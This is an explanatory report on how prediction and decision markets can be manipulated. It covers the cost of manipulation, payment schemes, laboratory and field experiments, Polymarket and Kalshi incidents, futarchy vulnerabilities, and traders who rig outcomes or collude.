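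Alternatively, she can push A's price just below 50 cents. If nobody responds, the company chooses B and the market refunds her bets on A, so she pays nothing. But the next trader can expect to earn $201 by buying A back up to 60 cents. If that happens, the company chooses A, and the manipulator expects to lose the same $201.

She can also move both prices until they meet somewhere in between:

| Price at which B overtakes A | Her expected loss if nobody responds | Expected profit from restoring A | Her expected loss with weighted payments |
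|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | $0 | $201 | $201 |
| 55 cents | $50 | $51 | $101 |
| 60 cents | $204 | $0 | $204 |

Overpricing B is the safest choice under the highest-price rule, but another trader could still try to profit by pushing A below 50 cents and then selling B down. That trader expects to gain $204 if nobody then restores A's price and to lose $201 if somebody does, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of somebody restoring it is about 50% or less.

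The last column applies if the company chooses partly at random and weights the payments, so that pushing A's price down is no longer free. The cheapest manipulation is to lower A's price and raise B's until they meet in the middle, because moving both prices a little costs less than moving one a lot. Weighting also lets later traders profit from correcting either price, so the manipulator must trade last or be ready to pay again.

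Random choice also reduces what she gets for her money. If the company chooses the favourite 90% of the time, she raises B's chance from 10% to 90%, so her expected gain is only 80% of what B is worth to her. Spending $101 is still worthwhile if B is worth more than about $126. A strictly proper payment scheme ensures that she earns the most from the market by reporting honestly, but it doesn't limit what she can earn outside the market.

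Whether she is deterred depends on the size of her stake relative to the market's liquidity. To deter a trader who would gain $1 million from B, the sponsor would need liquidity of about $79 million. If both prices started at 50 cents, the sponsor would expect to pay honest traders about $1.6 million for finding the right prices, which is more than the stake.

Manipulation also costs more the worse B is. With liquidity of $10,000 and weighted payments, the cheapest manipulation costs about $1 if B's true chance is 59%, $924 if it is 30% and $2,968 if it is 10%. The market therefore protects most against the worst choices and hardly at all when the actions are almost equally good.

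### Why no budget is quite enough

Many decisions are a matter of degree, such as how much to spend, and for these decisions even a small stake leads to some dishonesty. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) gives the example of a city that asks experts how likely a hurricane is before deciding how much to invest in flood barriers.

Suppose the city will spend $10 million times the probability that one expert reports. The expert has ties to a builder that bring her 1% of the spending, and the city pays her up to $1 million for accuracy under a quadratic rule. If she exaggerates the probability by x, she gains $100,000 × x through the builder and expects to lose $1 million × x² from the city. Her most profitable exaggeration is 5 percentage points, which gains her $5,000 and has an expected cost of $2,500. Doubling the accuracy payment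 would halve the exaggeration, but no finite payment would eliminate it, because as the exaggeration shrinks, its expected cost falls faster than its benefit.

Wüthrich and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If a decision depends on the experts' beliefs at all, no payment scheme with a finite budget can always produce the decision that honest reports would have produced. When the city averages several forecasts, the unavoidable distortion is roughly proportional to

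(total outside stakes ÷ budget) × (responsiveness² ÷ number of experts)

where responsiveness is how much spending changes with the average forecast. Doubling the number of experts halves the distortion if their combined stakes stay the same. If every new expert brings an equally large stake, it makes no difference. Halving the responsiveness cuts the distortion to a quarter, but the city then makes less use of what the experts know. Wüthrich and colleagues get close to the theoretical minimum by concentrating the payments where the decision is most sensitive to the forecasts.

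Bribes are easier to deal with, because a briber has to make a profit. Suppose the expert has no ties of her own, but a builder that earns 10% of the city's spending can promise her a percentage of that spending. Each 1% it promises leads her to raise spending by $500,000, which earns the builder $50,000. But the builder must pay her 1% of all the spending, including what the city would have spent anyway. If honest advice would lead the city to spend more than $5 million, no bribe is worth paying. If honest advice would lead it to spend $3 million, a bribe is profitable, and the city would need a larger budget to prevent it. This result assumes that the builder pays a percentage of total spending. A builder that could somehow pay only for the increase would not face the same cost.

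### Profiting from the manipulator

The blogger Matthew Yglesias objected that polluters could easily afford to lose money in climate futures markets if that undercut support for clean energy laws. Hanson replied in *Rah Price Manipulators* that such people would make the markets more accurate, because other traders would enter to win their money.

The argument comes from a model in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009). It builds on a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which an informed trader bets alongside people who trade at random, and competition sets the price based on total orders. If random trading doubles, the informed trader can hide larger bets in it, so she bets twice as much and earns twice as much. The price is as accurate as before, and it becomes more accurate if the larger profits lead people to do more research.

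Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who wants the price to be near a target and whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from it. The other traders don't know her target, but they know what to expect on average. If they expect her to push the price up by 5 cents, they correct for it, so the average push doesn't affect the price. The unpredictable part of her trading works like random trading. In the model, more uncertainty about her target can therefore increase average accuracy, because it makes information more profitable.

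A manipulator can still move the price. If she wants a high price more strongly than the other traders expected, the price will end up too high. Hanson's claim is about the average over all the aims she might have had, and he says it is not "an absolute guarantee".

The model assumes that traders are risk-neutral, know that somebody may be manipulating the price, and can learn more if they try. They also need enough money to bet against the manipulator. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that early studies relied largely on exchanges such as Iowa's, which limited each person's exposure to a few thousand dollars. A much richer trader may be hard to outbid, especially if others base their estimates partly on the price and mistake her purchases for news.

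Hanson and Oprea's argument requires that people profit by correcting the manipulator, but in a decision market with the highest-price rule, anyone who sells the overpriced B back to its proper price only gets a refund. Their argument therefore applies better to a market with weighted payments. Even there, average accuracy may not be what the decision maker needs, because a polluter will probably spend most when a vote is close and the law would hurt her most. There could then be fewer errors overall but more of them where they do the most damage.

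### When only the manipulator has the information

More research can't help if nobody else can find out what the manipulator knows. Chen, Gao and colleagues study this case. In their example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs a market on whether flu will be widespread and uses the final price to decide how much vaccine to buy. A vaccine supplier trades first, and a second trader, who has other information and no stake, trades last. Each can trade only once.

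In one of their examples, with liquidity set at $10,000, the supplier gains $100 for every percentage point on the final price. Her private information puts the chance of widespread flu at either 64% ("high") or 54% ("low"). Convincing the second trader that the chance is high rather than low raises the final price by 10 points, which is worth $1,000 to her.

| The supplier reports | Expected loss if her information is high | Expected loss if it is low |
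|---|---|---|
| 54% | $205 | $0 |
| 64% | $0 | $210 |
| 75% | $298 | $1,031 |

If the second trader believed a report of 64%, a supplier with low information would make that report falsely, spending $210 to gain $1,000. The second trader knows this, so he doubts the report even when it is true. But a supplier with high information can report 75%. He can believe that report because it would cost her more than the $1,000 gain if her information were low. She gives up $298 to be believed, he collects that money by correcting the price, and the final price reflects everything they both know. The economist Michael Spence similarly argued that able workers take degrees to prove their ability, because studying is easier for them than for less able workers.

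In other equilibria, a supplier with low information sometimes copies one with high information, so the second trader can't tell them apart. Chen, Gao and colleagues argue that the informative equilibria are more natural, but their model does not rule out the others.

Sometimes no informative equilibrium exists. In another of the paper's examples, the supplier's information matters a lot when the second trader's is high and very little when it is low, and when one trader's information is high, the other's is usually low. With one choice of numbers, being believed to have high information is worth about $9,604 to a supplier whose information is low and only $396 to one whose information is high. Any report expensive enough to deter the first supplier from lying costs too much for the second to make honestly. This can't happen in a logarithmic market if the two traders' information is independent.

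A large stake does more damage if the second trader is unsure whether it exists. A trader with high information and no stake would report 64%, and a supplier with low information could make the same report at a cost of $210. Chen, Gao and colleagues prove that some information is then always lost, even if everyone knows the probability that the first trader has a stake. They do not show that the loss is large. If such stakes are rare, the second trader can usually believe a high report. The sponsor could also raise liquidity above about $48,000, so that the lie would cost more than the $1,000 it brings in.

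Uncertainty about the manipulator helps in Hanson and Oprea's model because it makes research profitable for other people, but it hurts here because no amount of research can replace what the supplier knows.

### Paying experts for decisions they dislike

If the decision maker knows what an expert wants, it can compensate her when she doesn't get it. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, a company's strategy officer asks a division head to forecast demand for a new product, and will fund its development if the forecast is high enough. Suppose funding is worth $50,000 to the division head. The company can pay her for accuracy as usual and add $50,000 if it rejects the product. She then gains $50,000 from either decision, so only the accuracy payment gives her a reason to prefer one forecast to another.

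Boutilier proves that every payment scheme that keeps such an expert honest pays her a proper score minus whatever she gains from the decision. The company could deduct $50,000 for approval instead of adding it for rejection, but she might then refuse to give a forecast. The company does not have to tell her in advance how it will decide, as long as she can check afterwards which decision it made.

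The scheme requires the company to know her preferences. If it knows the value of each result to her only to within $20,000, she may gain up to $40,000 by lying, or up to $20,000 if the company estimates every value in the same way, such as by taking the midpoint of its range. Accuracy payments limit the size of her lie. If an error of x costs her $1 million × x², a possible gain of $20,000 could not justify a lie of more than about 14 percentage points. Since a lie matters only if it changes the decision, the company can save money by making the penalties steepest near the point where its decision would change.

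Compensation is reasonable for an employee whose interests are small and fairly well known. It makes little sense for an expert whose stake is as large as the company's. In an open market with anonymous traders, no one could calculate how much compensation each trader should get. People would also have a reason to exaggerate how much they disliked a decision. Even when the company knows everyone's preferences, Boutilier finds no way to avoid a subsidy that grows in proportion to the number of experts.

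### Letting people vote for what they want

People with a stake may have less reason to distort a forecast if they can influence the decision openly. In *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, Monroe and Waggoner (2024) design a two-stage process for groups whose members have both preferences and information. One of their examples is a non-profit corporation whose shareholders vote on a proposal that would also affect the climate.

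The members first forecast how each option would affect outsiders, using a prediction market or a similar scheme. They then buy votes for or against each option. The total cost rises with the square of the number of votes, so two votes cost four times as much as one. The organiser uses the forecasts to add votes on behalf of outsiders, then draws an option at random, with odds that strongly favour the one with the most votes. With two options, a lead of two votes gives an 88% chance of winning.

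Since every option has some chance of being chosen, the organiser can weight the forecasting payments so that members can't expect to earn more from their forecasts by changing the vote. Members may still distort a forecast to help the option they want. Monroe and Waggoner limit this by making the forecasting payments large compared with any one member's stake.

With two options, the process guarantees a minimum share of the best possible total welfare, counting both members and outsiders. The share depends on how large that total is compared with the most any single member could gain from an option. If the total is 1,000 times as large, the process achieves at least 89% of it, less an allowance for distorted forecasts. If the total is only 10 times as large, the guarantee falls to 31%.

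The proof assumes that members know one another's preferences and that their private information concerns only the effects on outsiders. The organiser also needs to know roughly the size of the largest stake to set the price of votes, and must work out how outsiders would vote in equilibrium. Monroe and Waggoner suggest letting the members vote first and adding the outsiders' votes afterwards. This would be easier to run, but they have not analysed how people would try to exploit it.

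## Experiments and field evidence on moving market prices

Hanson and Oprea's argument that manipulators attract traders who correct the price depends on how quickly and fully those traders respond. Researchers have tested this by paying people to distort prices in laboratory markets and by placing random bets in real ones. The results range from no loss of accuracy to prices that contained no information.

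Except for the urn experiment by Teschner and colleagues, these studies used markets whose contracts pay out regardless of what anyone decides. A trader who corrects a wrong price in such a market can expect to profit. Under the highest-price rule she may get only a refund, so decision markets could be easier to manipulate than the results suggest.

### Paid manipulators in the laboratory

In an experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), some traders received a bonus that depended on the median price. These traders did not make prices less accurate, because the others allowed for their bias when deciding which offers to accept. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, point out that this market had only one asset, whose price did not reflect everything the traders jointly knew even without manipulation. The manipulators therefore had less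 room to reduce its accuracy.

*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2013) reached the opposite conclusion. The experiment added forecasters who watched the trading but did not trade, and who then made costly investments. Without manipulators, prices fell short of the theoretical ideal but still improved the forecasts. According to Choo and colleagues' summary of the results, prices were useless when manipulators were present, and inexperienced forecasters tended to be wrong more often than right.

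In both experiments, everyone knew the market contained manipulators, so knowledge alone can't explain the difference. The incentives probably matter more. Hanson, Oprea and Porter paid their manipulators a bonus on top of their trading profits, so distorting the price cost them money. Deck and colleagues gave theirs plenty of money and a single aim, to mislead the forecasters.

### When suspicion is enough

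Choo and colleagues wanted a market that worked well without manipulators, so that any damage they caused would be easy to see. They ran 14 sessions, each with eight traders, four managers and 14 rounds of trading. In each round, one of three possible states was true. Half the traders learned that one of the other two states was false, and the other half learned that the remaining one was false. No trader could identify the true state alone, but they could by combining their information.

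The traders then had two minutes to trade three contracts, each paying 10 units of laboratory money if its state was true. The managers saw the price of every trade and voted for either the status quo or one of three policies, each suited to one of the states.

Two of the eight traders were potential manipulators, and in each round there was a 50% chance that they had different interests from everybody else. In half of the sessions, the experimenters announced whether they did. In the other half, the managers and the other traders knew only the odds. When the manipulators were active, the payments were:

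| Policy adopted | Managers and other traders | Manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| Suits the true state | +400 | −400 |
| Suits the state that the manipulators know is false | −400 | +1,000 |
| Suits the other false state | −400 | −400 |
| Status quo | +100 | +100 |

The manipulators had a very strong incentive, because getting the managers to adopt their favourite policy instead of the right one was worth 1,400 units, while each trader started the round with cash and contracts worth 250. Only two of the other six traders knew that the manipulators' favourite state was false. Those two could not push its price down very far, because the rules did not let them sell contracts they didn't own.

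Even so, the contract with the highest price usually identified the true state. The last column shows what each manager would have earned on average if they had always adopted the policy that the prices favoured:

| | Highest price identified the true state | Average payment for following it |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulators | Over 90% of rounds | Over 320 |
| Manipulators, announced | 75% | 200 |
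| Manipulators, unannounced | 68% | 144 |

The status quo paid 100, so following the prices was the better policy in every case. But when the managers only suspected there were manipulators, they gave up 37% of what they could have gained, although the prices were as accurate as in rounds where everyone knew there were none. When there were manipulators, the managers often chose the status quo or voted against the prices. On average they earned less than if they had ignored the market.

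Some of this caution was understandable. A manager should prefer a policy to the status quo only if she thinks it has at least a 62.5% chance of being right, and unannounced manipulators reduced the prices' accuracy to slightly above that. Voting for a policy that the prices did not favour is harder to justify, since the managers had no information of their own.

Choo and colleagues cite another experiment, by Maciejovsky and Budescu, which suggests that people may be too suspicious of markets in particular. When some participants had a reason to mislead the others, markets made better use of the available information than group discussions did. Yet both participants and outside observers trusted the groups more. A sponsor may therefore have to make a market hard to manipulate and also persuade decision makers that it is.

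### Bets at the racetrack and on elections

Laboratory traders are usually students with a few minutes to think about an artificial question. In a study published in 1998, Colin Camerer instead tested whether he could mislead people betting on horse races. Racetrack odds depend on how much money people have bet on each horse, so a large bet makes a horse look more popular. Camerer bet on horses he chose at random and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later.

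If other people had mistaken Camerer's bets for inside information and copied them, the odds should have stayed different after he cancelled. But Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, report that the effect seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes. They suggest that regular racegoers largely agree on what the odds should be because they have seen so many similar races. Cancelling the bets also accounts for much of the reversal, since it removed his money from the odds even if nobody else responded.

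Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf also tried to move prices in the Iowa exchange's markets on the 2000 presidential election. They made 15 bets in two related markets and found no lasting effect. With so few bets, though, a small lasting effect would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

Researchers have studied attempts to manipulate American election markets in the early twentieth century. In the past, politicians often bet on themselves to make their chances look better. In Berlin's 1999 state election, a party openly asked its supporters to push up its price in a prediction market. It is hard to tell whether such attempts succeed, because nobody knows what the prices would otherwise have been. A 2004 review by Wolfers and Zitzewitz nevertheless concluded that manipulation had little visible effect on prices, except briefly.

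### Random trades in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi avoided this problem with a much larger experiment on Manifold, the play-money site that hosted the coin market. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In the first group they bought until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in the second they pushed it down by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing. The trades opened a gap of 10 points between the first two groups, and any gap that remained later must have been due to the trades or to chance.

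| Time after the trade | Remaining gap | Share of the push that traders had undone |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days, markets still open | 5.9 points | 41% |

The margin of error puts the 60-day figure between about 3.6 and 8.1 points, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Rasooly and Rozzi also spent little to get these results. They excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units of play money to move. That amount was worth $2 in donations to charity, the only way users could turn their winnings into real money.

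Rasooly and Rozzi suggest two reasons why traders only partly reverse a push to a market price. Traders have limited money and dislike risk, so they stop betting against a wrong price before they have fully corrected it. They may also treat the price itself as evidence and move their beliefs toward it. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, 11 traders who ignored what the price might reveal undid 40% of a push, while 61 such traders undid 82%. When 11 traders gave the market price 80% of the weight in forming their beliefs, they undid only 16%.

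The real markets followed a similar pattern. The table compares how much of the push traders undid within a week in different kinds of market:

| Feature of the market | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% |
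| At least the median total trading volume | 31% | 19% |

A second forecast elsewhere probably helps because traders can check the price against it. But only the difference for recent trading was statistically significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi also could not assign these features at random, so popular markets may be harder to manipulate partly because their questions are easier.

The Manifold traders may have been acting reasonably. They could not tell a random bet from an informed one, and if most bets reflect somebody's information, it makes sense to leave part of a price change in place. This helps explain why Rasooly and Rozzi reached a different conclusion from Hanson, Oprea and Porter, whose laboratory traders knew that some people were trying to distort the price and could allow for it. The Manifold traders had no particular reason to be suspicious.

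The field experiment also did not test Hanson and Oprea's claim that traders will do more research if they expect regular manipulation, because a single unexpected bet in each market gave them no reason to. Rasooly and Rozzi's results therefore show that a manipulator can have a lasting effect on a price, but not that a market where everyone expects manipulation would be less accurate on average.

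The experimenters made one bet of a standard size in each market. Real manipulators might do better by betting repeatedly, varying the amounts or posting misleading comments. But bigger bets would not necessarily work better, since a sudden jump to an implausible price could make other traders suspicious.

### The same test with real money

Manifold later introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars at about one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated their experiment on 110 of these markets, this time moving each price by 4 points. They spent $1,729, or about $16 per market.

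The gap between the two groups fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six days, so traders had closed 42% of the initial gap by then. The uncertainty range for the six-day gap is about 1.8 to 7.5 points. Manifold suspended most of these markets on the day data collection was due to end, so seven-day prices exist for only 89 of them. The gap in those markets was 3.5 points, close to the 4 points Rasooly and Rozzi had assumed when they planned the experiment.

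Traders corrected prices faster in the real-money markets than in the play-money experiment, possibly because the real-money markets were busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, traders reversed 43% of the manipulation's effect on price in real-money markets and 51% in play-money markets. These results give little evidence that real money made the markets harder to manipulate.

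The experiments can't show what would happen in markets with millions of dollars at stake. Rasooly and Rozzi expect that a manipulated price change of the same size might last longer there, because other traders would need more money to reverse it and might assume that anyone willing to spend so much knew something. But very large markets also tend to have many active traders, and in the play-money experiment the busier markets recovered faster.

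### A simulated rich trader

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* offers some theoretical guidance on large bets, using a simulation with no real traders. One of its motivating examples is a French trader who bet $45 million on Donald Trump in 2024 and temporarily raised Trump's odds on the betting site Polymarket. Trump won, which illustrates how hard it can be to tell a manipulator from a confident bettor.

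The simulated traders each start with $100 to $1,000 and bet on an election. At every step, they receive a noisy signal of public opinion and combine it with their previous belief. The simulation then adds a trader with a much larger budget and a mistaken view of the candidates' chances.

This trader can move the price, but usually not for long. The distortion is proportional to the trader's share of the money in the market multiplied by the size of the mistake. The distortion is larger and lasts longer if the other traders follow the market price or are slow to change their minds.

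If traders give their previous belief 30% of the weight at each step, a mistake shrinks to 9% of its original size after two steps, but if they give it 90%, the mistake takes about seven steps to halve. How readily traders accept new information can therefore determine whether a distortion outlasts the decision.

The simulation's reassuring result depends partly on the assumption that ordinary traders keep receiving signals that are correct on average. A market on the effects of an untried policy might have no such signals to bring the price back.

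### Thin political markets

In early 2026, a Polymarket user called Fine-Tributary spent more than $44,000 betting that Matt Mahan, the mayor of San José, would become governor of California. The bets pushed the market's estimate of his chances to 96%, according to an August 2026 article on the Thai business site bangkokbiznews that draws partly on reporting by Bloomberg. Other traders then bet against Mahan and gradually brought the price down, but by then the *New York Post* and the *California Post* had reported that he was attracting enormous support.

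The article contrasts the market's 96% chance of winning with polls that put Mahan's support at about 4%. But a candidate with 4% support in a crowded race may have a chance of winning well above or below 4%. For example, San José Spotlight reported that Mahan had a 13% chance on Kalshi, another betting exchange, in a market with $4 million in bets, when polls put his support below 5%. Traders might reasonably have expected him to gain support, but a 96% chance is much harder to defend.

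bangkokbiznews also reported that a few hundred dollars might be enough to move some of Kalshi's odds by 10 percentage points. CNN's Harry Enten had quoted a Kalshi market on the next Speaker of the House of Representatives in which people had traded only $16,000 in total. The estimate of a few hundred dollars comes from the order book of a market of similar size, which lists the offers that traders are waiting for someone to accept. It is a calculation of the immediate effect of a bet, so it doesn't show how long the new price would last or that anyone has manipulated the Speaker market.

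News coverage makes even short-lived manipulation more worthwhile. CNN and CNBC both signed deals with Kalshi in December 2025. Rupar and Legum (2026), in *How Kalshi infects the news*, counted 58 CNBC articles over the following months that did little more than advertise a Kalshi market. One reported that traders expected Spencer Pratt to reach the second round of the Los Angeles mayoral election. He came third, and some of his supporters cited the earlier odds as evidence of fraud.

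A candidate with a 90% chance of winning should lose one time in ten, so a wrong forecast alone is not a sign of manipulation. But someone who wants a headline only has to distort the price until a journalist sees it. *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (The Straits Times, 2026), published shortly before the US midterm elections in November, described experts' fears that people would try to sway the markets, or that voters would trust the odds too much and wrongly suspect fraud if the results were different.

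A manipulator may be able to move a price without trading. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets and the midterms* (2026) covers a man who published fake polls as a stunt and denied trying to profit from the attention. If he had wanted to move the odds, a convincing fake poll could have led other people to do it with their own money. The theoretical cost of moving a correct price is calculated as if the manipulator paid for the whole change herself, so it can overstate what she would pay if she spread false information.

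### Organisations that follow conditional prices

Some blockchain organisations use conditional prices to determine their decisions. They issue tokens that resemble company shares, and their members measure success by the token's price. MetaDAO is the best-known example.

When someone proposes a project, traders can buy and sell the organisation's token in two conditional markets, one for adopting the proposal ("pass") and one for rejecting it ("fail"). The software adopts the proposal if the average pass price over a set period exceeds the average fail price by a required margin.

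Averaging prices over the trading period makes it expensive to change the decision with a last-minute trade. Suppose the period is three days, the pass and fail prices are both $1, and the proposal passes if the average pass price is at least 2% higher than the average fail price. If a trader pushes the pass price up to $1.10 for the final hour, the average rises by only about 0.14%. She would have to push it up to $2.44 to make the proposal pass in that hour alone. She will usually do better to hold the pass price at $1.02 for all three days, but she must then buy from everyone who wants to sell at that price during that time.

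### Raising the pass price without creating value

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that manipulating the price may be affordable. In one of its examples, someone proposes that an organisation pay her consulting company $1 million for work the organisation does not need. Each token will be worth 98 cents if the proposal passes and $1 if it fails. To get the proposal through, she has to hold the pass price at $1.02, so she loses 4 cents on each token she buys.

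| Tokens that others sell to her | Her loss on the tokens | Her gain after the $1 million payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| 20 million | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| 25 million | $1 million | None |

If she gives up and the proposal fails, the market cancels her purchases and she loses only the cost of submitting it.

Without short selling, only people who already own tokens can sell to her, and some may refuse even though she is offering $1.02 for tokens worth 98 cents. Many own tokens because they think the organisation is worth more than its market price. Members who value their tokens at $1.10 would rather keep them, even if they think the proposal would reduce that value by two cents. Short selling would let outsiders bet against the proposal too, although they would risk losing money if it turned out better than it looked.

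The numbers in the example are hypothetical, and the result depends on how many tokens people would sell. Rasooly and Rozzi found that traders often correct only part of a price change, which makes the problem plausible, but their markets were small and had no conditional contracts. A $1 million transfer would also give the other members a strong reason to organise against it.

The post describes several subtler ways to profit, which do not all involve overpaying for tokens:

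- **Doing the work only if necessary.** A proposer asks for $300,000 to do a job that will cost her $180,000, under terms that let her avoid doing it. If she doesn't do the work, she loses 3 cents on each token she buys to keep the pass price up. That is cheaper than doing the job unless others sell her more than 6 million tokens. If they do, she can do the work after all, which makes the tokens worth what she paid.
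- **Leaving out important details.** Suppose a vague proposal is probably bad, but might be a good one whose details the proposer is keeping secret. A sceptic expects to make $26,000 by betting against the bad version and to lose $60,000 if it is the good one. She will refuse to bet if she thinks the good version has more than about a 30% chance, even though she thinks the proposal is probably bad.
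- **Exploiting selection bias.** A proposer can ask for money before an important fact about the project is known. If the organisation will probably approve the project only if the news is good, the pass price reflects the good news, although the project would lose money on average.
- **Making rejection worse.** A supplier can threaten to withdraw its services if the organisation rejects an overpriced contract. If the threat is believable, the fail price drops and the proposal passes. The traders have priced both outcomes correctly, but the organisation would have been better off with a reputation for refusing such demands.

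Only the first of these requires the proposer to buy tokens for more than they are worth. The proposer with a vague project may also have to overpay, but her secrecy reduces the number of people willing to sell to her. Better traders can't solve the last problem, because the prices already reflect the threat.

### The case for gatekeepers

The post therefore recommends that people review proposals before trading begins. Reviewers could reject vague proposals, optional promises and threats, and insist on contracts that the organisation can enforce. They would not have to decide whether a project was a good investment, since the market would still be used for that.

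This would let the reviewers pass their own harmful proposals and block anyone else's attempt to stop them. The organisation would be replacing the risk of market manipulation with the risk of corrupt reviewers, and it adopted futarchy partly to avoid depending on such people. The post's author knows of no other solution that would deal with all of these problems, but does not claim that none exists.

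A commenter replied that the market might protect itself better than this suggests. The commenter recalled a developer who asked Kleros, another blockchain organisation, to hire him at above the market rate when it had no vacancy. His salary alone might have reduced the value of Kleros's tokens by 1% or 2%. But the commenter would have valued them 5% to 10% less if the proposal had passed, because that would have been a sign that politics now mattered more than merit at Kleros.

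Traders in the $1 million example who reasoned this way might value a token at 93 cents instead of 98 if the proposal passed. The proposer would then lose 9 cents on each token, and her scheme would stop being profitable after about 11 million tokens instead of 25 million.

The author answered that most of this extra discount is selection bias. Passing the proposal would mainly reveal that the organisation was already easy to exploit, and would do less to make it so. The bias helps in this case, but other proposers can use it to get bad projects approved, and removing it would also remove this protection. Some members would also keep their tokens despite the larger discount, and a serious enough threat could still outweigh it.

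To deal with selection bias, the post recommends a version of Dynomight's scheme, in which the organisation settles only a few markets and decides those proposals at random. This works against proposers who exploit news that has yet to arrive, but it creates an opening for people who just want money. Suppose the organisation settles 5% of its markets and tosses a coin to decide those proposals. A request for $1 million then has a 2.5% chance of being approved by luck alone. That chance is worth $25,000 on average to the proposer, so the organisation would need either a very high submission fee or somebody to reject such requests before the draw.

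## Changing the outcome or its measurement to win a bet

A software engineer can sometimes delay a product's release while her colleagues bet on the date, as Chakraborty and Das point out in *Trading On A Rigged Game*.

Suppose the market gives the release an 80% chance of being on time, so a $1 contract on a late release costs 20 cents. The engineer buys 1,000 of these contracts for $200, then ignores a serious bug, which raises the chance of a late release to 90%. Her contracts now have an expected payout of $900. If the price rises to 90 cents, it will be an accurate forecast, but only because she sabotaged the release.

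The engineer profits from the bet itself, so unlike someone who distorts a correct price, she doesn't need an outside stake. Anyone who bets against her expects to lose, so Hanson and Oprea's argument that manipulators attract people who profit by correcting them doesn't hold here.

Strictly proper payments don't stop a forecaster from changing the outcome or its measurement. The quadratic rule pays more when the outcome is easier to predict, so it rewards a forecaster just as much for rigging the result as for finding out what it will be.

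### When interference pays

Suppose a trader holds N contracts that pay $1 each, and can raise their chance of winning by d at a cost of c. She expects to gain from interfering if

N × d > c

The engineer raised her chance of winning by 70 percentage points, which is worth $700 on 1,000 contracts. She would go ahead unless her effort, any money she spent, and the punishment she risked together outweighed that gain.

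Market designers can change each of these terms. Suppose a trader holds 50,000 contracts that pay if an asset is above a set price at noon. She can raise her chance of winning by 30 percentage points if she spends $5,000 buying the asset in the last ten seconds.

| Rule | Contracts | Increase in chance | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 50,000 | 30 points | $5,000 | $10,000 |
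| Limit of 10,000 contracts each | 10,000 | 30 points | $5,000 | −$2,000 |
| Longer horizon | 50,000 | 5 points | $5,000 | −$2,500 |
| Settlement on a one-minute average | 50,000 | 30 points | $30,000 | −$15,000 |

A position limit works only if she can't open more accounts. A longer horizon gives the asset more time to move well away from the threshold, so a push of the same size is less likely to change the result. With a one-minute average, she has to hold the price up for six times as long, which I assume here costs six times as much.

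### Paying people not to cause harm

Some interference is welcome. If the engineer had bet on an on-time release and then worked weekends to achieve it, the company would have been pleased. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) therefore look for "principal-aligned" payment schemes, which never reward people for making things worse. Their examples of the danger are a market on terrorist attacks that encourages terrorism and a company market on a product's release that encourages sabotage.

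When there is only one expert, Othman and Sandholm's payment for success does not reward her for sabotage. If sabotage cut the chance of success from 50% to 10%, her expected payment for an honest forecast would fall from 0.25 to 0.01. Under the quadratic rule, it would rise from 0.5 to 0.82.

Preventing harmful actions becomes expensive when there are many forecasters. Hanson's market costs the sponsor little, but it lets a trader who lowers the forecast profit from failure. Shi and colleagues prove that with n people, a scheme that never rewards harmful actions must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as one that ignores the danger. A company that could run an ordinary market among 50 employees for $10,000 might need about $500,000 for such a scheme. Shi and colleagues find a similar overpayment when the scheme's designer is unsure what the company wants, or when people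 can take only certain actions.

### Traders who decide the result together

Chakraborty and Das study what happens when several people can both trade and influence the outcome. One application is a market in which students bet on the ratings they will give a course instructor.

In their model, Alice trades first and Bob second, and then each votes 0 or 1. Contracts pay the average of the two votes. Both have private information about the right answer, but Bob might not trade, in which case he votes honestly. Under the quadratic rule, each trader receives

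(outcome − old price)² − (outcome − new price)²

Suppose the price starts at 50% and Alice lowers it. She will now vote 0, since a low result pays her more. Bob can see this, so he knows that the outcome will be 0 if he agrees with her and 50% if he doesn't. Either way he can set the price to exactly the right number, and he votes for whichever outcome pays him more:

| Alice's price | Bob's gain if he votes 0 | Bob's gain if he votes 1 | Alice's gain if Bob votes for his own profit |
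|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 if he votes 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.16 | −0.16 |

Alice does best by stopping at 25%, which leaves Bob just enough profit to join her. He then lowers the price to zero and they both vote 0, with Alice taking three-quarters of the winnings. They don't need to communicate, because Bob can infer the plan from her trade. The final price is perfectly accurate, but Bob's information about the instructor didn't affect it. Alice's price indicates only which way she thought an honest Bob would probably vote.

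In the alternative equilibrium, Alice sets the price to the average vote she really expects. This happens only when Bob is likely enough to stay out of the market. For example, if Alice is 75% sure which way Bob's information points, the chance that he stays out must be above about 95%.

In the model, each trader has half of the votes and can vote falsely without penalty. In a class of 200 students, one vote would hardly change the average rating, so d would be tiny. In many company projects, though, two or three people can decide whether the work is finished on time.

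### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

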